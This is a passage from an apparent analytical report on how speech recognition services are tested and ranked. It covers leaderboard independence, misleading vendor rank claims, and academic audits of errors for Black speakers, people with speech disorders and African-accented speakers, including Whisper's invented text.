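Companies can also use defamation law against critics, with or without a contract. In December 2007, *Charlatanry in forensic speech science* (Eriksson and Lacerda, 2007) criticised lie detectors that analyse the voice, including one made by the Israeli company Nemesysco. Eriksson and Lacerda, two Swedish professors of phonetics, had reviewed fifty years of research and found no scientific evidence that lie detectors work. They had not tested Nemesysco's product. As Lacerda explained in *A critical phonetic perspective on truth verification by advanced voice analysis technology*, they studied the method described in the public patent and found no evidence that it might work.

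The journal's British publisher, Equinox, removed the article from its website after Nemesysco demanded its withdrawal, leaving only an abstract, The Local (2009) reported. According to a publisher's note dated 4 December 2008, Nemesysco called the allegations "highly defamatory" and inaccurate, and objected that nobody had given it a chance to comment. The company also warned the two researchers that it might sue them for libel if they wrote about the subject again, according to the Uehiro Centre's *Lies, libel and layered voice analysis* (2009).

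The withdrawal drew attention to the article, and copies soon circulated online. In March 2009, Nemesysco's head of sales and marketing sent a press release in reply, as Neuroskeptic (2009) reported in *Nemesysco Strike Back, in Press Release Form*.

Independent tests of the product supported the two professors. In a 2007 study at the Oklahoma County Jail, researchers tested Nemesysco's software and a competing program by asking people under arrest about recent drug use and comparing their answers with drug tests. According to lecture slides about the withdrawn article, also titled *Charlatanry in Forensic Speech Science*, the study found no support for voice stress analysis, and different users of the software often disagreed. A laboratory study published in 2009 found that Nemesysco's system did about as well as chance at telling truth from lies.

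These results are evidence of whether the product worked, but not of whether the article was defamatory, because "charlatanry" accuses people as well as judging a technology. Equinox withdrew the article without a court ruling on whether it was defamatory.

### Services that change after the test

Even when nobody obstructs a test, the results describe an online service only as it was on that day, because the vendor can replace the model running on its servers. Deepgram reserves the right to change its services with or without notice. AssemblyAI may modify its services at any time and promises reasonable efforts to announce major changes. Soniox may replace models and promises reasonable efforts to warn customers of "material deprecations or breaking changes" where practical. A new version that made more errors with Scottish callers wouldn't break anyone's software, so Soniox might not announce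 it.

These terms show only what the vendors may do. How often they change a model's accuracy without announcing it is unknown, partly because few outsiders repeat their tests.

Repeating a test takes little work once the reference transcript exists, but small changes are hard to interpret. Li and Ray found differences of up to 0.4 points between two consecutive runs. A tester who measured 6.0% in March and 6.3% in June couldn't conclude that the vendor had changed the model, but a rise to 8% would be strong evidence that it had. Running the recordings several times on each date would make smaller changes detectable.

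Tests are easier to repeat when the software runs on the user's own machine. Inscribe recorded that it tested Apple's recognisers on macOS 26.5.1, so others can repeat the test on the same version. A downloaded copy of an open model stays the same even if the developer releases a new version.

Academic results are especially likely to be out of date, because writing, peer review and publication take months. Alsayegh and Masood's 2026 paper reports results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by September of that year Microsoft was comparing itself with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. The older figures still matter to customers who use the older model, but a new buyer can't learn from them how well Google's current product transcribes people with speech disorders.

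## Third-party leaderboards and their independence

How far a buyer can trust a leaderboard depends on who pays for it, who chooses the recordings and what vendors can learn about the test in advance.

### NIST's sealed tests

Long before commercial leaderboards, speech researchers compared their systems in evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST gave everyone the same audio, kept the reference transcripts and scored all the results the same way. It opened one series, on recorded meetings, to anyone interested. Microsoft based its 2016 claim of human parity on phone calls from a NIST evaluation.

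For a 2020 test, NIST (2020) used English recordings that simulate emergency workers talking against background noise. It planned to give participants about ten hours of audio without transcripts. Half came from the previous year's test, and scores on that half would appear on a live public leaderboard. The other half was new, and NIST would release those scores only after the test closed. Participants wouldn't know which recordings were in which half. A team that tuned its system to the leaderboard would learn, once the second scores came out, whether its improvement carried over to the new recordings.

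NIST's *OpenASR21 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2021) covers 15 languages with little training data, such as Somali and Guarani. For each language it attempted, a team had to enter a system trained on the same ten hours of speech, so a company couldn't win just by owning more recordings. Teams could also enter systems trained on more data. During the test week, a team could submit each type of system up to five times per language, and it saw only the overall score. Because the final leaderboard showed each team's best result, this limit gave teams fewer chances at a lucky score.

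Both plans let participants publish their own results but forbid them to advertise that they won or to claim that NIST endorses their product. The 2021 plan also forbids them to advertise any rank. In 2020, anyone who quoted the public leaderboard had to add a disclaimer that "this should not be interpreted as a product testing exercise". NIST has a similar advertising rule for a test of speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices.

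In 2021, NIST required participants to get other teams' written consent before publicly comparing results with theirs. This resembles the benchmarking bans in some vendors' contracts, but it does less harm because NIST publishes the results itself. The 2020 plan has a bigger gap because it let teams appear under an anonymous name, so a vendor could hide a bad result.

Buyers could not use either test to choose a product. Participants ran their own software and sent NIST the text, so a company could enter a research system that it didn't sell. NIST banned transcription by hand but had to trust participants to comply. Both plans are also more than five years old.

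### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis tests commercial services by sending recordings to the same interfaces that customers use. Its accuracy index for prerecorded audio covers about eight hours of English. Half the weight goes to a private dataset called AA-AgentTalk, and a quarter each goes to the corrected versions of VoxPopuli and Earnings22, the latter containing six earnings calls.

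To make the private set, Artificial Analysis recruited people from 17 accent groups to read scripted requests aloud on their own phones and computers. About 70% of the recordings were made in quiet indoor rooms, and in a quarter of the recordings the speaker talks quickly, quietly, slightly out of breath or in some other particular style. Staff went through about 1,300 recordings and kept 469, checking that each transcript matched its audio. If they mostly dropped recordings that were hard to understand, the set is easier to transcribe than real calls.

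In the February results, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an error rate of 1.6% on the private set, 4.1% on the earnings calls and 1.8% on VoxPopuli. Its overall score was

0.5 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 4.1 + 0.25 × 1.8 ≈ 2.3%

The weights roughly match each set's share of the audio, but they still reflect the firm's choices because it decided how much audio to record. A buyer who transcribes only earnings calls would weight the sets quite differently. The table gives error rates in per cent and shows who would have ranked first with other weights.

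| Place | Official weights | Private set only | Earnings calls only | VoxPopuli only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (2.3) | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (1.6) | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (4.1) | Google Gemini 3 Pro (1.7) |
| Second | Google Gemini 3 Pro (2.9) | AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro (2.3) | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.4) | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (1.8) |
| Third | Mistral Voxtral Small (3.0) | Google Gemini 3 Flash (2.5) | NVIDIA Parakeet v3 (4.9) | Mistral Voxtral Small (1.8) |

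AssemblyAI's model came second on the speech closest to a voice agent's, and NVIDIA's Parakeet came third on the earnings calls, but neither made the overall top five.

First place was much more secure. Gemini 3 Pro missed the top three on the private set and the earnings calls, so its error rates there were at least about 2.5% and 4.9%. At those rates, its overall score would be 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 4.9 + 0.25 × 1.7 = 2.9%, which matches its actual score, so the true rates can't be much higher. Scribe v2's error rates were therefore about 0.9 and 0.8 points lower on those two sets and 0.1 points higher on VoxPopuli. Gemini 3 Pro would have come first only if VoxPopuli had made up roughly 90% of the overall score.

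Artificial Analysis sends services whole earnings calls where it can but cuts them into shorter pieces for those that can't handle the full length. It also asks models that accept instructions to transcribe verbatim. An open model's score can depend even more on which company hosts it. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed error rates of 4.1%, 4.5% and 10.1% for Whisper Large v3 on three different hosts.

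Developers could fit their models to half of the index in the way Lebryk and colleagues studied, because they can download the two public sets with their corrected transcripts. A developer who gained one percentage point on both sets would improve the overall score by half a point. In November, that would have lifted a model from joint 11th place (2.5%) to joint third (2.0%).

The private half isn't completely secret either. To test an online service, Artificial Analysis has to send it the recordings, and the standard terms of Deepgram and AssemblyAI allow them to train on customers' audio unless the customer opts out, which Artificial Analysis may well have done. But anyone testing an online service can hide only the reference transcripts from the vendor, and a vendor that kept the audio could have it transcribed.

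### Who pays Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions, which it describes in *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. Small organisations pay $417 a month per user. Large ones negotiate a price for a plan that includes advice on AI strategy and custom tests of models. According to Summify's summary of an interview with the firm's founders, companies throughout the AI industry also pay for private benchmarking. Some of them may be vendors that the firm ranks.

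Artificial Analysis says that providers can't pay for results, changes in method or a listing. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest. But the firm still has a financial incentive to keep vendors that buy a lot of private tests, and the rule doesn't require it to disclose which ranked vendors are customers.

Artificial Analysis lists Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, among its backers, so the firm isn't entirely separate from the company that runs the Open ASR Leaderboard. This doesn't show that anyone has influenced a ranking.

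Vendors apparently learn some results before launch. Microsoft quoted its ranks on the Artificial Analysis index in its launch posts for the two versions after MAI-Transcribe-1. Unless it added the ranks later, it knew them before it announced the models. Artificial Analysis also published its score for MAI-Transcribe-1 on launch day, but that alone proves little because the firm aims to test leading models within 24 hours of their release.

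Early access can be harmless, as when a vendor uses it to spot a faulty connection that would have spoiled its score. It becomes a problem if a vendor can test several versions privately and publish only the best, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. Nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis allows this, but its published method and independence policy don't rule it out.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face's leaderboard is much easier to check because it uses public recordings and anyone can download the scripts that produce the scores. A developer who wants a model listed submits a script along with its own results, and the operators run the script themselves before updating the ranking. By March 2026 they had added 56 models this way, according to Srivastav and colleagues.

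The Open ASR Leaderboard has three main rankings, for English clips of up to about 30 seconds, longer English recordings, and five other European languages. In March, Cohere's Transcribe led on the short clips with an average error rate of 5.42%, just ahead of a Zoom model with 5.47%. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was seventh on the short clips but first on both the long recordings (7.32%) and the other languages (2.67%). A vendor that announces first place should therefore say which ranking it means.

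The operators have some stake in the results. Of the 86 systems, 18 came from NVIDIA, whose staff helped write the paper, and five from Hugging Face itself. There is little sign that Hugging Face favoured its own models, since its Distil-Whisper had an error rate of 7.21%, well behind the leaders. The open scripts also make favouritism hard to hide. The bigger risk is that the organisers choose datasets and normalisation rules that happen to suit the models they know best.

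The operators can't rule out that developers have trained on the public recordings. They try to limit the risk by including in each ranking at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which restrains companies that respect the licence. They also look for models that do suspiciously well on one dataset, although a model fitted to all the datasets wouldn't stand out.

### Private recordings from companies that sell training data

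In May 2026, Hugging Face added 11 private sets of English recordings to its leaderboard, about 30 hours in all. The data company Appen supplied seven and its competitor DataoceanAI supplied four. Six sets contain people reading aloud and five contain spontaneous conversation, with American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. Hugging Face publishes average scores for reading, conversation, American accents and other accents, but no score for any single set, so developers can't see which supplier's recordings their models need to improve on.

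Developers see their averages before anyone else, because they confirm the results as the last step of a submission. Hugging Face doesn't explain what happens if a developer dislikes the results and withdraws the model. Developers can also skip the checks by reporting their own scores on the public sets, but those scores appear on a separate, unverified leaderboard. A score quoted by a vendor could come from either leaderboard, so it helps to check which one.

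Appen (2026) lists ways of gaming a leaderboard, including collecting training data that resembles a known test. Appen's own business raises a similar concern, because a customer could buy recordings made with the same methods as the private test, and perhaps with the same kinds of script and microphone. Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, objected in a comment on Hugging Face's announcement that both suppliers sell datasets to companies that train speech recognisers. Chu added that good open datasets get overlooked because their creators have no sales teams.

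Hugging Face largely accepts the first point. It has asked both suppliers not to give the test recordings to their clients, but acknowledges that similar data could still help those clients. It gives each supplier's recordings equal weight, which halves the effect of an advantage on one supplier's sets. But if being an Appen customer lowered a developer's error rate on Appen's sets by two points, its private average would still improve by a full point, which is 20 times the gap between Cohere and Zoom on the public recordings in March. On open datasets, Hugging Face replied that anyone can propose one.

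Its other safeguard is to leave the private sets out of the default average. Readers can switch them on, and a column headed "Rank Δ" then shows how many places each model has moved. Leaving them out keeps the suppliers' customers from gaining an advantage in the main ranking, but it also leaves that ranking entirely dependent on recordings that any developer can train on.

A model that drops many places when the private sets are included may have been fitted to the public ones. It may instead be bad at conversation, which makes up a larger part of the private recordings, or at Australian accents. Comparing its private averages for reading and conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

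In November, Bezzam and staff of the supplier, Liva AI, announced two more accents in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard added Besimple AI's test of email addresses, file paths and similar items in December. Zhong and Bezzam use a fixed version of an open language model as the judge, so outsiders can repeat the judging as well. These additions make the leaderboard more useful to a company with callers in Lagos or Cairo, but they also give companies that sell data or testing services a growing part in designing it.

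### Leaderboards that vendors and toolmakers run

Coval and Cekura sell tools for testing voice agents, and Daily, the company behind Pipecat, sells the infrastructure that such agents run on. None of them needs a particular recogniser to win, but all three gain publicity when a vendor advertises its rank, which gives them a reason to keep vendors interested in taking part. Superwhisper, which sells a dictation app, tested recognisers on publicly available recordings.

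Hume AI, a voice company, ranks speech recognisers on accented speech, emotional speech, speech over background noise or music, and conversation. It uses Hugging Face's scoring method and describes its numbers as "directly comparable" with Hugging Face's. But the two leaderboards use different recordings, so a model with an error rate of 6% on one and 8% on the other hasn't necessarily done worse on the second.

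A test can be fully reproducible without being independent. Modulate, which sells speech recognition, has released six hours of recordings with 3,245 names and other entities for anyone to download. If Modulate published a false score on them, a competitor could quickly expose it by rerunning the test, but the rerun wouldn't show whether Modulate had chosen names that its own model handles well. Artificial Analysis sells no recogniser, but nobody outside the firm can repeat the private half of its index.

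### Ranks as advertisements

NIST's rules would have prohibited much of the advertising that now follows a good result. On 13 July 2026, Modulate (2026) announced that it ranked first of 88 models on the Open ASR Leaderboard. The rank was for average accuracy on public English recordings. In the same press release, Modulate called its product the "fastest, most accurate, and most cost-efficient" speech-to-text model for real-world use. Speech Technology Magazine's *Modulate Tops Hugging Face's Transcription Benchmark* repeated the rank and Modulate's claim to beat larger companies on accuracy, speed and cost, and included no outside comment.

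Modulate points out in *Transcription results* (2026) that the leaderboard doesn't measure price. The claim is nonetheless close to the truth on price. In Artificial Analysis' November table, Modulate's model cost $0.42 per 1,000 minutes, and only one paid service was cheaper. Of the other 67 entries, 52 were faster. Its error rate of 4.2% put it 42nd.

Modulate's model ranked first on one leaderboard and 42nd on another, a strikingly large gap given that both use VoxPopuli and Earnings22. Artificial Analysis may have tested a different version of the model from the one on the Open ASR Leaderboard, and half of its index comes from private recordings. Competing models had also improved by November. Fitting the model to public recordings could produce the same gap, but the two ranks alone don't show that Modulate did this.

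Modulate was still claiming first place on 19 August, so the lead seems to have lasted at least five weeks. By then the company was using the rank in its sales material. In *Assembly AI Alternative*, Modulate puts the rank above the headline and claims higher accuracy "On Real-World Audio", based on Earnings22, a set of earnings calls, and VoxPopuli, a set of speeches in the European Parliament. In its documentation, Modulate averages its results on the same two sets and calls them a "contact-centre subset". On recorded meetings, the model that led the board got 14.9% of words wrong.

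Some companies advertise ranks they no longer hold. NVIDIA's *Which Speech Recognition Models Deliver the Lowest Word Error Rates* (2026), a page updated in June, ranked the company's Parakeet v2 first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, with an error rate of 6.05%. The model had been tenth in March with the same error rate. In July, NVIDIA's *What is the single most accurate open-source speech recognition model available* (2026) recommended Canary-Qwen, with an error rate of 5.63%, although open models from Cohere and IBM had been ahead of it since at least March. NVIDIA probably copied its figures from an older version of the leaderboard.

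xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has claimed first place on several tests of voice agents and recognisers. Aigazine reported that its Grok Voice Agent led Big Bench Audio in December 2025 with 92.3%. That test puts 1,000 spoken reasoning questions to speech-to-speech models, which take in speech and answer aloud without a separate recogniser. By March, Aigazine had it in second place with 92.9%, behind a model with about 97%. Its score had gone up slightly while its rank went down.

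In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) combined three tests of voice models, covering reasoning, conversational timing and carrying out tasks. A Grok model came second with 75.7%, behind OpenAI's with 77.2%. In August, Elon Musk posted that Grok Voice was first. According to Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1*, he was referring to a single test of carrying out tasks by voice, on which the latest Grok model came first with 56.5%.

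The company had ranked first among 32 models for streaming recognition on Artificial Analysis. By late November, the list had grown to 54 models and Zoom was first. On finished recordings, the company's Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 was ninth.

A model's leaderboard score can change while its name stays the same. On 22 September, Artificial Analysis announced that StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese company StepFun, had taken first place for transcribing finished recordings, with an error rate of 1.7%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) predicted pressure on established providers' prices. Two months later, the model had an error rate of 2.5% and was tied for 11th place. It cost $6.67 per 1,000 minutes, four times as much as Microsoft's more accurate MAI-Transcribe-2.

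StepFun may have changed the service, or Artificial Analysis may have corrected a mistake or rerun the test with other settings. Small shifts are common. Voxtral Small went from 3.0% in February to 2.8% in November, and Gemini 3 Flash from 3.2% to 2.9%, probably because Artificial Analysis had relaxed its formatting rules. But a shift of 0.8 points is larger than the gap between first and tenth place in November. A vendor that quotes a rank should give the date, the column and the number of systems, and a buyer should still check the current table.

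### A checklist for independence

Buyers can put five questions to any leaderboard. The table answers them for the three main examples.

| Question | NIST (2021 test) | Artificial Analysis index | Open ASR Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The US government | Subscribers and companies that order private tests | Hugging Face, with private recordings from data companies |
| What is secret? | The reference transcripts | The transcripts for half of the index | The private sets, which the default average leaves out |
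| Who chooses the systems? | Any team could enter | The firm, by importance and performance | Mostly the developers who submit them |
| Can vendors reply before publication? | They see their own scores during the test | The firm has no published rule | Developers confirm their results |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Only the scoring method | Only the public half | All of the public part |

If developers decide whether to submit their systems to a leaderboard, they can keep weak products off it, and buyers can learn little from a product's absence. Artificial Analysis can include a vendor that would rather not appear, but its criteria for inclusion, "industry significance" and competitive performance, leave room for judgement.

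Giving vendors a right of reply helps accuracy, as long as they can't veto results, because they know their own settings best and can point out real mistakes. The safest rule would let them comment on a result and have the comment published, but not let them withdraw the result.

A leaderboard cannot keep its test set fully secret and also make its results fully reproducible. A tester could get much of the benefit of each by keeping a test set private while it is in use, then publishing the audio, the transcripts and every system's output when a new set replaces it. Outsiders could then check old rankings without anyone being able to train on the current set.

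## Academic audits of unequal errors and invented text

Leaderboards rank products mainly by average error rate, which can hide a group of speakers for whom a product works badly. Suppose a recogniser gets 4% of words wrong for nine speakers in ten and 20% wrong for the tenth. Its average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6%, so it ranks above a rival that gets 6% wrong for everybody. An average can also hide invented text, fluent phrases that nobody spoke. If every clip has 50 words and one transcript in a hundred includes an invented 18-word sentence, the WER rises by only 18 / 5,000, or 0.36 percentage points, even if the sentence is a made-up diagnosis.

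### The 2020 audit of five companies

The best-known audit of unequal errors, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested products from 2019, so its figures are out of date. It compared recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection, and were recorded in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The researchers cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and picked 2,141 from each group, matching the two sets on speakers' age and gender and on clip length.

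The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, 27% and 15%. Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%, perhaps because it transcribed in streaming mode. The average was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' clips but in only 1.6% of the white speakers'.

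To find out whether the words or the sound caused the gap, the researchers picked 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. The table gives the WER for these phrases in per cent.

| Company | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28 | 12 |
| IBM | 21 | 10 |
| Amazon | 18 | 8 |
| Google | 17 | 11 |
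| Microsoft | 13 | 7 |

The gap remained even when the speakers said identical words, so vocabulary and grammar can't explain it. Google had the smallest gap, with an error rate for Black speakers about one and a half times its rate for white speakers. Three public language models also predicted the Black speakers' words more easily, on average, than the white speakers'. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the recognisers had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech by Black people.

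The two groups came from different parts of the country, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the gap could be regional. Princeville had the highest error rates and was the only site where interviews were recorded on cassette tape. The test of identical phrases used the same recordings, so it can't rule out an effect of the tape. But the Washington interviews were digital, and their median error rate was still 31%, compared with 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. The median was only 20% in Rochester, where speakers used the fewest features of African American English. This pattern fits an effect of dialect better than one of equipment.

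Google and IBM responded to The Verge, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces. Google said it was committed to making progress and had worked on variations in speech for several years. IBM said it continued to improve its language and speech products. Neither company disputed the result or gave a figure in its response. The other three companies did not immediately respond.

### Whether the gap has closed

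Error rates on this kind of speech have clearly fallen. In AssemblyAI's 2026 comparison on long CORAAL interviews, its newest model had a WER of 12.9% and OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had 20.0%. The average in 2020 was 35%. The 2020 and 2026 tests used different selections of speech and different scoring rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

There is less evidence that the gap between groups has closed. Metzger and colleagues used eight datasets to compare 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, and found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking, according to Mojarad and Tang's *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026). The home-care study *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested two Amazon services and Whisper on patients talking to nurses. All three made fewer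 errors for white patients than for Black patients, but error rates were high overall, averaging 59%, 62% and 84%.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial services on people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. It estimated that the WER was 4.9 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, holding constant age, gender, education, aphasia, pauses and background noise. That gap is much smaller than the 16 points reported in 2020, but the speakers and tasks were too different to show how much the gap had narrowed.

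"Closing the gap" can also mean reducing either the difference between two groups' error rates or the ratio between them. In the 2020 audit, Microsoft's error rates for Black and white speakers were 27% and 15% on the interviews and 13% and 7% on the short phrases. The difference was 12 points on the interviews and 6 on the phrases, but the rate for Black speakers was nearly twice as high on both. A vendor that halved its error rates for everyone could truthfully say it had halved the gap in percentage points, even though the ratio had not changed.

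In a newer study, Mojarad and Tang tested five models on 10,036 CORAAL utterances and looked at two features of African American English: shortened endings ("tes'" for "test") and the omission of "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Omitting the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, while shortening an ending mainly affected the word itself. So pronunciation can explain errors on identical phrases, as Koenecke and colleagues found, and grammar can cause more of them in ordinary conversation. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

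The group with the highest error rates also varies between studies. In 2020 it was Black men, but *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a later study of four US dialects in which systems performed worst for women who spoke minority dialects. An auditor who reported error rates only by race, or only by gender, would have missed both results.

### Speechmatics' claim to beat Google and Amazon

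In October 2021, Speechmatics announced new software that, it said, cut errors for African American voices "by 45% versus Amazon, Apple, Google, and Microsoft". It reported an accuracy of 82.8% on data from the 2020 audit, compared with 68.6% for both Google and Amazon. In terms of errors, that is 17.2% against 31.4%, and the reduction is

(31.4 − 17.2) / 31.4 = 45%

The sentence's arithmetic is right for Google and Amazon but not for Microsoft and Apple. NBC DFW's *A Start-Up Says Its Voice Recognition Tech Beats Google and Amazon* gives the audit's accuracy figures as 73% for Microsoft and 55% for Apple. By the same formula, Speechmatics made 36% fewer errors than Microsoft and 62% fewer than Apple. Microsoft was the most accurate of the five companies in the audit, so a comparison with the best rival would have produced a smaller headline figure.

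The rivals' figures were also old. NBC DFW takes them from the 2020 paper, and Speechmatics dates the tests behind that paper to spring 2019. Speechmatics doesn't say in its announcement that it reran the other services, so it appears to have compared its late-2021 software with products about two and a half years older. It doesn't describe its scoring rules either, and treating filler words or spellings differently could account for part of the gap.

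The announcement gives no error rate for white speakers, so readers can't check Speechmatics's claim that its technology "dramatically reduces AI bias". If the new software got 9% of white speakers' words wrong, its error rate for Black speakers would still be nearly twice as high. The announcement quotes Koenecke on why fairness in speech recognition matters, but not on the product or the test.

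The claim that Speechmatics did better than Google and Amazon is plausible. When Kuhn and colleagues tested recordings of English lectures in June 2023, Speechmatics had an error rate of 3.3%, Amazon 4.4% and Google 20.1%. But they avoided strong accents, so their test doesn't replicate the 2021 result. The later audits of aphasia, dysarthria and African-accented English didn't include Speechmatics. Repeating the 2021 test would be fairly simple because the 2020 researchers published their data and code. The new test should include the white speakers and current versions of every product.

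### Speech disorders

People with speech disorders may depend on speech recognition more than others do. Aphasia, for example, often makes typing and writing difficult too. Mei and colleagues tested services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it. Every service's error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. Rev AI had the lowest error rates, 12% with aphasia and 6% without, and Microsoft had the highest, 17% and 9%.

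The researchers then used these results to criticise the standard way of auditing, which treats everyone with a condition as one group, as their own first step had done. The average error rate was 12% for people with anomic aphasia, who speak fluently but struggle to find words, and 31% for people with global aphasia, the most severe type. OpenAI's Whisper ranked third of six for anomic aphasia but last for global aphasia, so a clinic that relied on the overall ranking could choose badly for its patients.

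The researchers also object to scoring against only one kind of transcript. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service when they left most hesitations and repetitions in the transcript, and significantly worse when they removed them. To decide which version should count as correct, they asked people with aphasia. All six who answered preferred the cleanest version because it was closest to what they had meant to say. Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, but vendors and auditors usually make this choice without asking any users.

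The third objection is to relying on WER alone, which brings in invented text.

On 17 and 18 September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight services on speech from people with dysarthria, who have difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech. The 732 utterances came from eight speakers with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement. Here are the WERs for five of the services, in per cent.

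| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| OpenAI Whisper | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |

Averaged over all the utterances, AssemblyAI's error rate would be 27%, which isn't representative of its rate for any of the three groups. GPT-4o did best of the eight on mild dysarthria but clearly worse than AssemblyAI and Whisper on severe dysarthria. Deepgram's Nova-3 Medical had an error rate of 23.8% on moderate dysarthria, higher than the ordinary Nova-3's, possibly because Deepgram had tuned it for medical vocabulary instead of unusual speech.

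The audit is too small to predict how well a service will work for a particular person. It included only two speakers with mild dysarthria, two with moderate and four with severe. Among the four with severe dysarthria, each speaker's average error rate across services ranged from 49% to 78%. The speakers also wore head-mounted microphones, so error rates would probably be higher with a phone on a table. Alsayegh and Masood left out the speakers without dysarthria, so the figures don't show how much worse the services did for people with dysarthria than for others.

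### Invented text

*Careless Whisper*, a 2024 paper by Koenecke, Choi, Mei, Schellmann and Sloane, described invented text in Whisper's transcripts, which researchers call hallucinations. In one example, a speaker mentioned falling ill with "a fairly serious strain of viral something". Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Hallucinations are more dangerous than ordinary mistakes because they read naturally, so a doctor or caregiver who sees only the transcript has no reason to doubt them.

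The same five researchers looked for hallucinations again in the aphasia audit and confirmed them in 56 of Whisper's transcripts, or 0.9% of the 6,185 clips. They describe this rate as comparable with the earlier result. The true rate may be higher, since they checked only some of the transcripts by hand. Of the 56 transcripts, 53 came from people with aphasia. That is 1.2% of their clips, compared with 0.2% for the other speakers, even though the other speakers' clips were nearly twice as long on average.

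Pauses probably explain much of this difference. People with aphasia pause more, and clips with a larger share of silence were significantly more likely to contain invented text. Whisper also produced more hallucinations when the researchers added silence and made other small edits to some recordings. Having aphasia still raised the risk after the researchers allowed for pauses. They found no invented text in the other five services, but all the transcripts date from October 2023, before many of today's recognisers existed.

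Newer versions of Whisper still invented text in 2025, but users could largely prevent it from adding words after a recording had ended. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, Wright, Liberman and colleagues (2025) tested eight systems on nearly ten hours of poetry readings and discussions. Whisper's default model, large-v3-turbo, added 1,601 words or word fragments after recordings had ended. With two settings that OpenAI had introduced to reduce hallucinations, it added none.

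These settings also moved Whisper from seventh place to second, by reducing its error rate from 11.2% to 9.5%. Kuhn and colleagues had switched off another Whisper setting in 2023 because it led to transcripts longer than the recordings. Both teams had good reasons, but a customer who installed Whisper without changing its settings would have got worse results than their tables suggest.

Models that combine speech recognition with a language model can also produce text in the wrong language. In the dysarthria audit, GPT-4o sometimes did this with severely impaired English speech. When Alsayegh and Masood told it to transcribe in English, word for word, its error rate on severe dysarthria fell from 60.1% to 52.9%. They also capped each utterance's error rate at 100%. The cap keeps a few extreme transcripts from dominating the mean, but a long invented passage then counts no more against a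 service than a blank transcript. A buyer worried about false statements would also want a count of invented passages.

### African-accented English

Most of the public test sets contain mainly American and British speech. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025) tested 19 recognisers on seven sets of English recordings with more than 100 African accents. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 2.0% on LibriSpeech audiobooks and 26.5% on AfriSpeech-200, a set of recordings of people reading aloud. On recordings full of African names, numbers and spoken commands, the rate was 35.7% for Microsoft's Azure and 52.5% for GPT-4o Transcribe.

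All the researchers work at Intron Health, which sells speech recognition, so this was not an independent audit. Intron's models came first on six of the seven sets. The company also made several of the sets, and it trained its newest model on African speech. The benchmark's test recordings are separate from the training data, and some have accents that the training data lacks, but Intron still had an advantage because it collected both.

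The paper's text also overstates the rivals' error rates. Ashungafac and colleagues write that Whisper and NVIDIA's Parakeet had error rates above 70% on medical conversations or recordings full of names, but their table gives 29% to 43%. Some of the highest error rates may have little to do with accents. IBM's Granite had an error rate of 34% on AfriSpeech-200 but nearly 100% on long conversations, which suggests that it couldn't handle the length.

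The general finding is more credible than the ranking because researchers without a competing product found something similar. Ashungafac and colleagues describe an earlier audit of speakers born in 171 countries, which found the highest error rates among those from sub-Saharan Africa. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an error rate of 130% on the medical conversations, so it must have added at least 30 words for every 100 in the reference transcript. Whether those words were invented or repeated, the transcripts would have been useless to a clinic.

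### Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people

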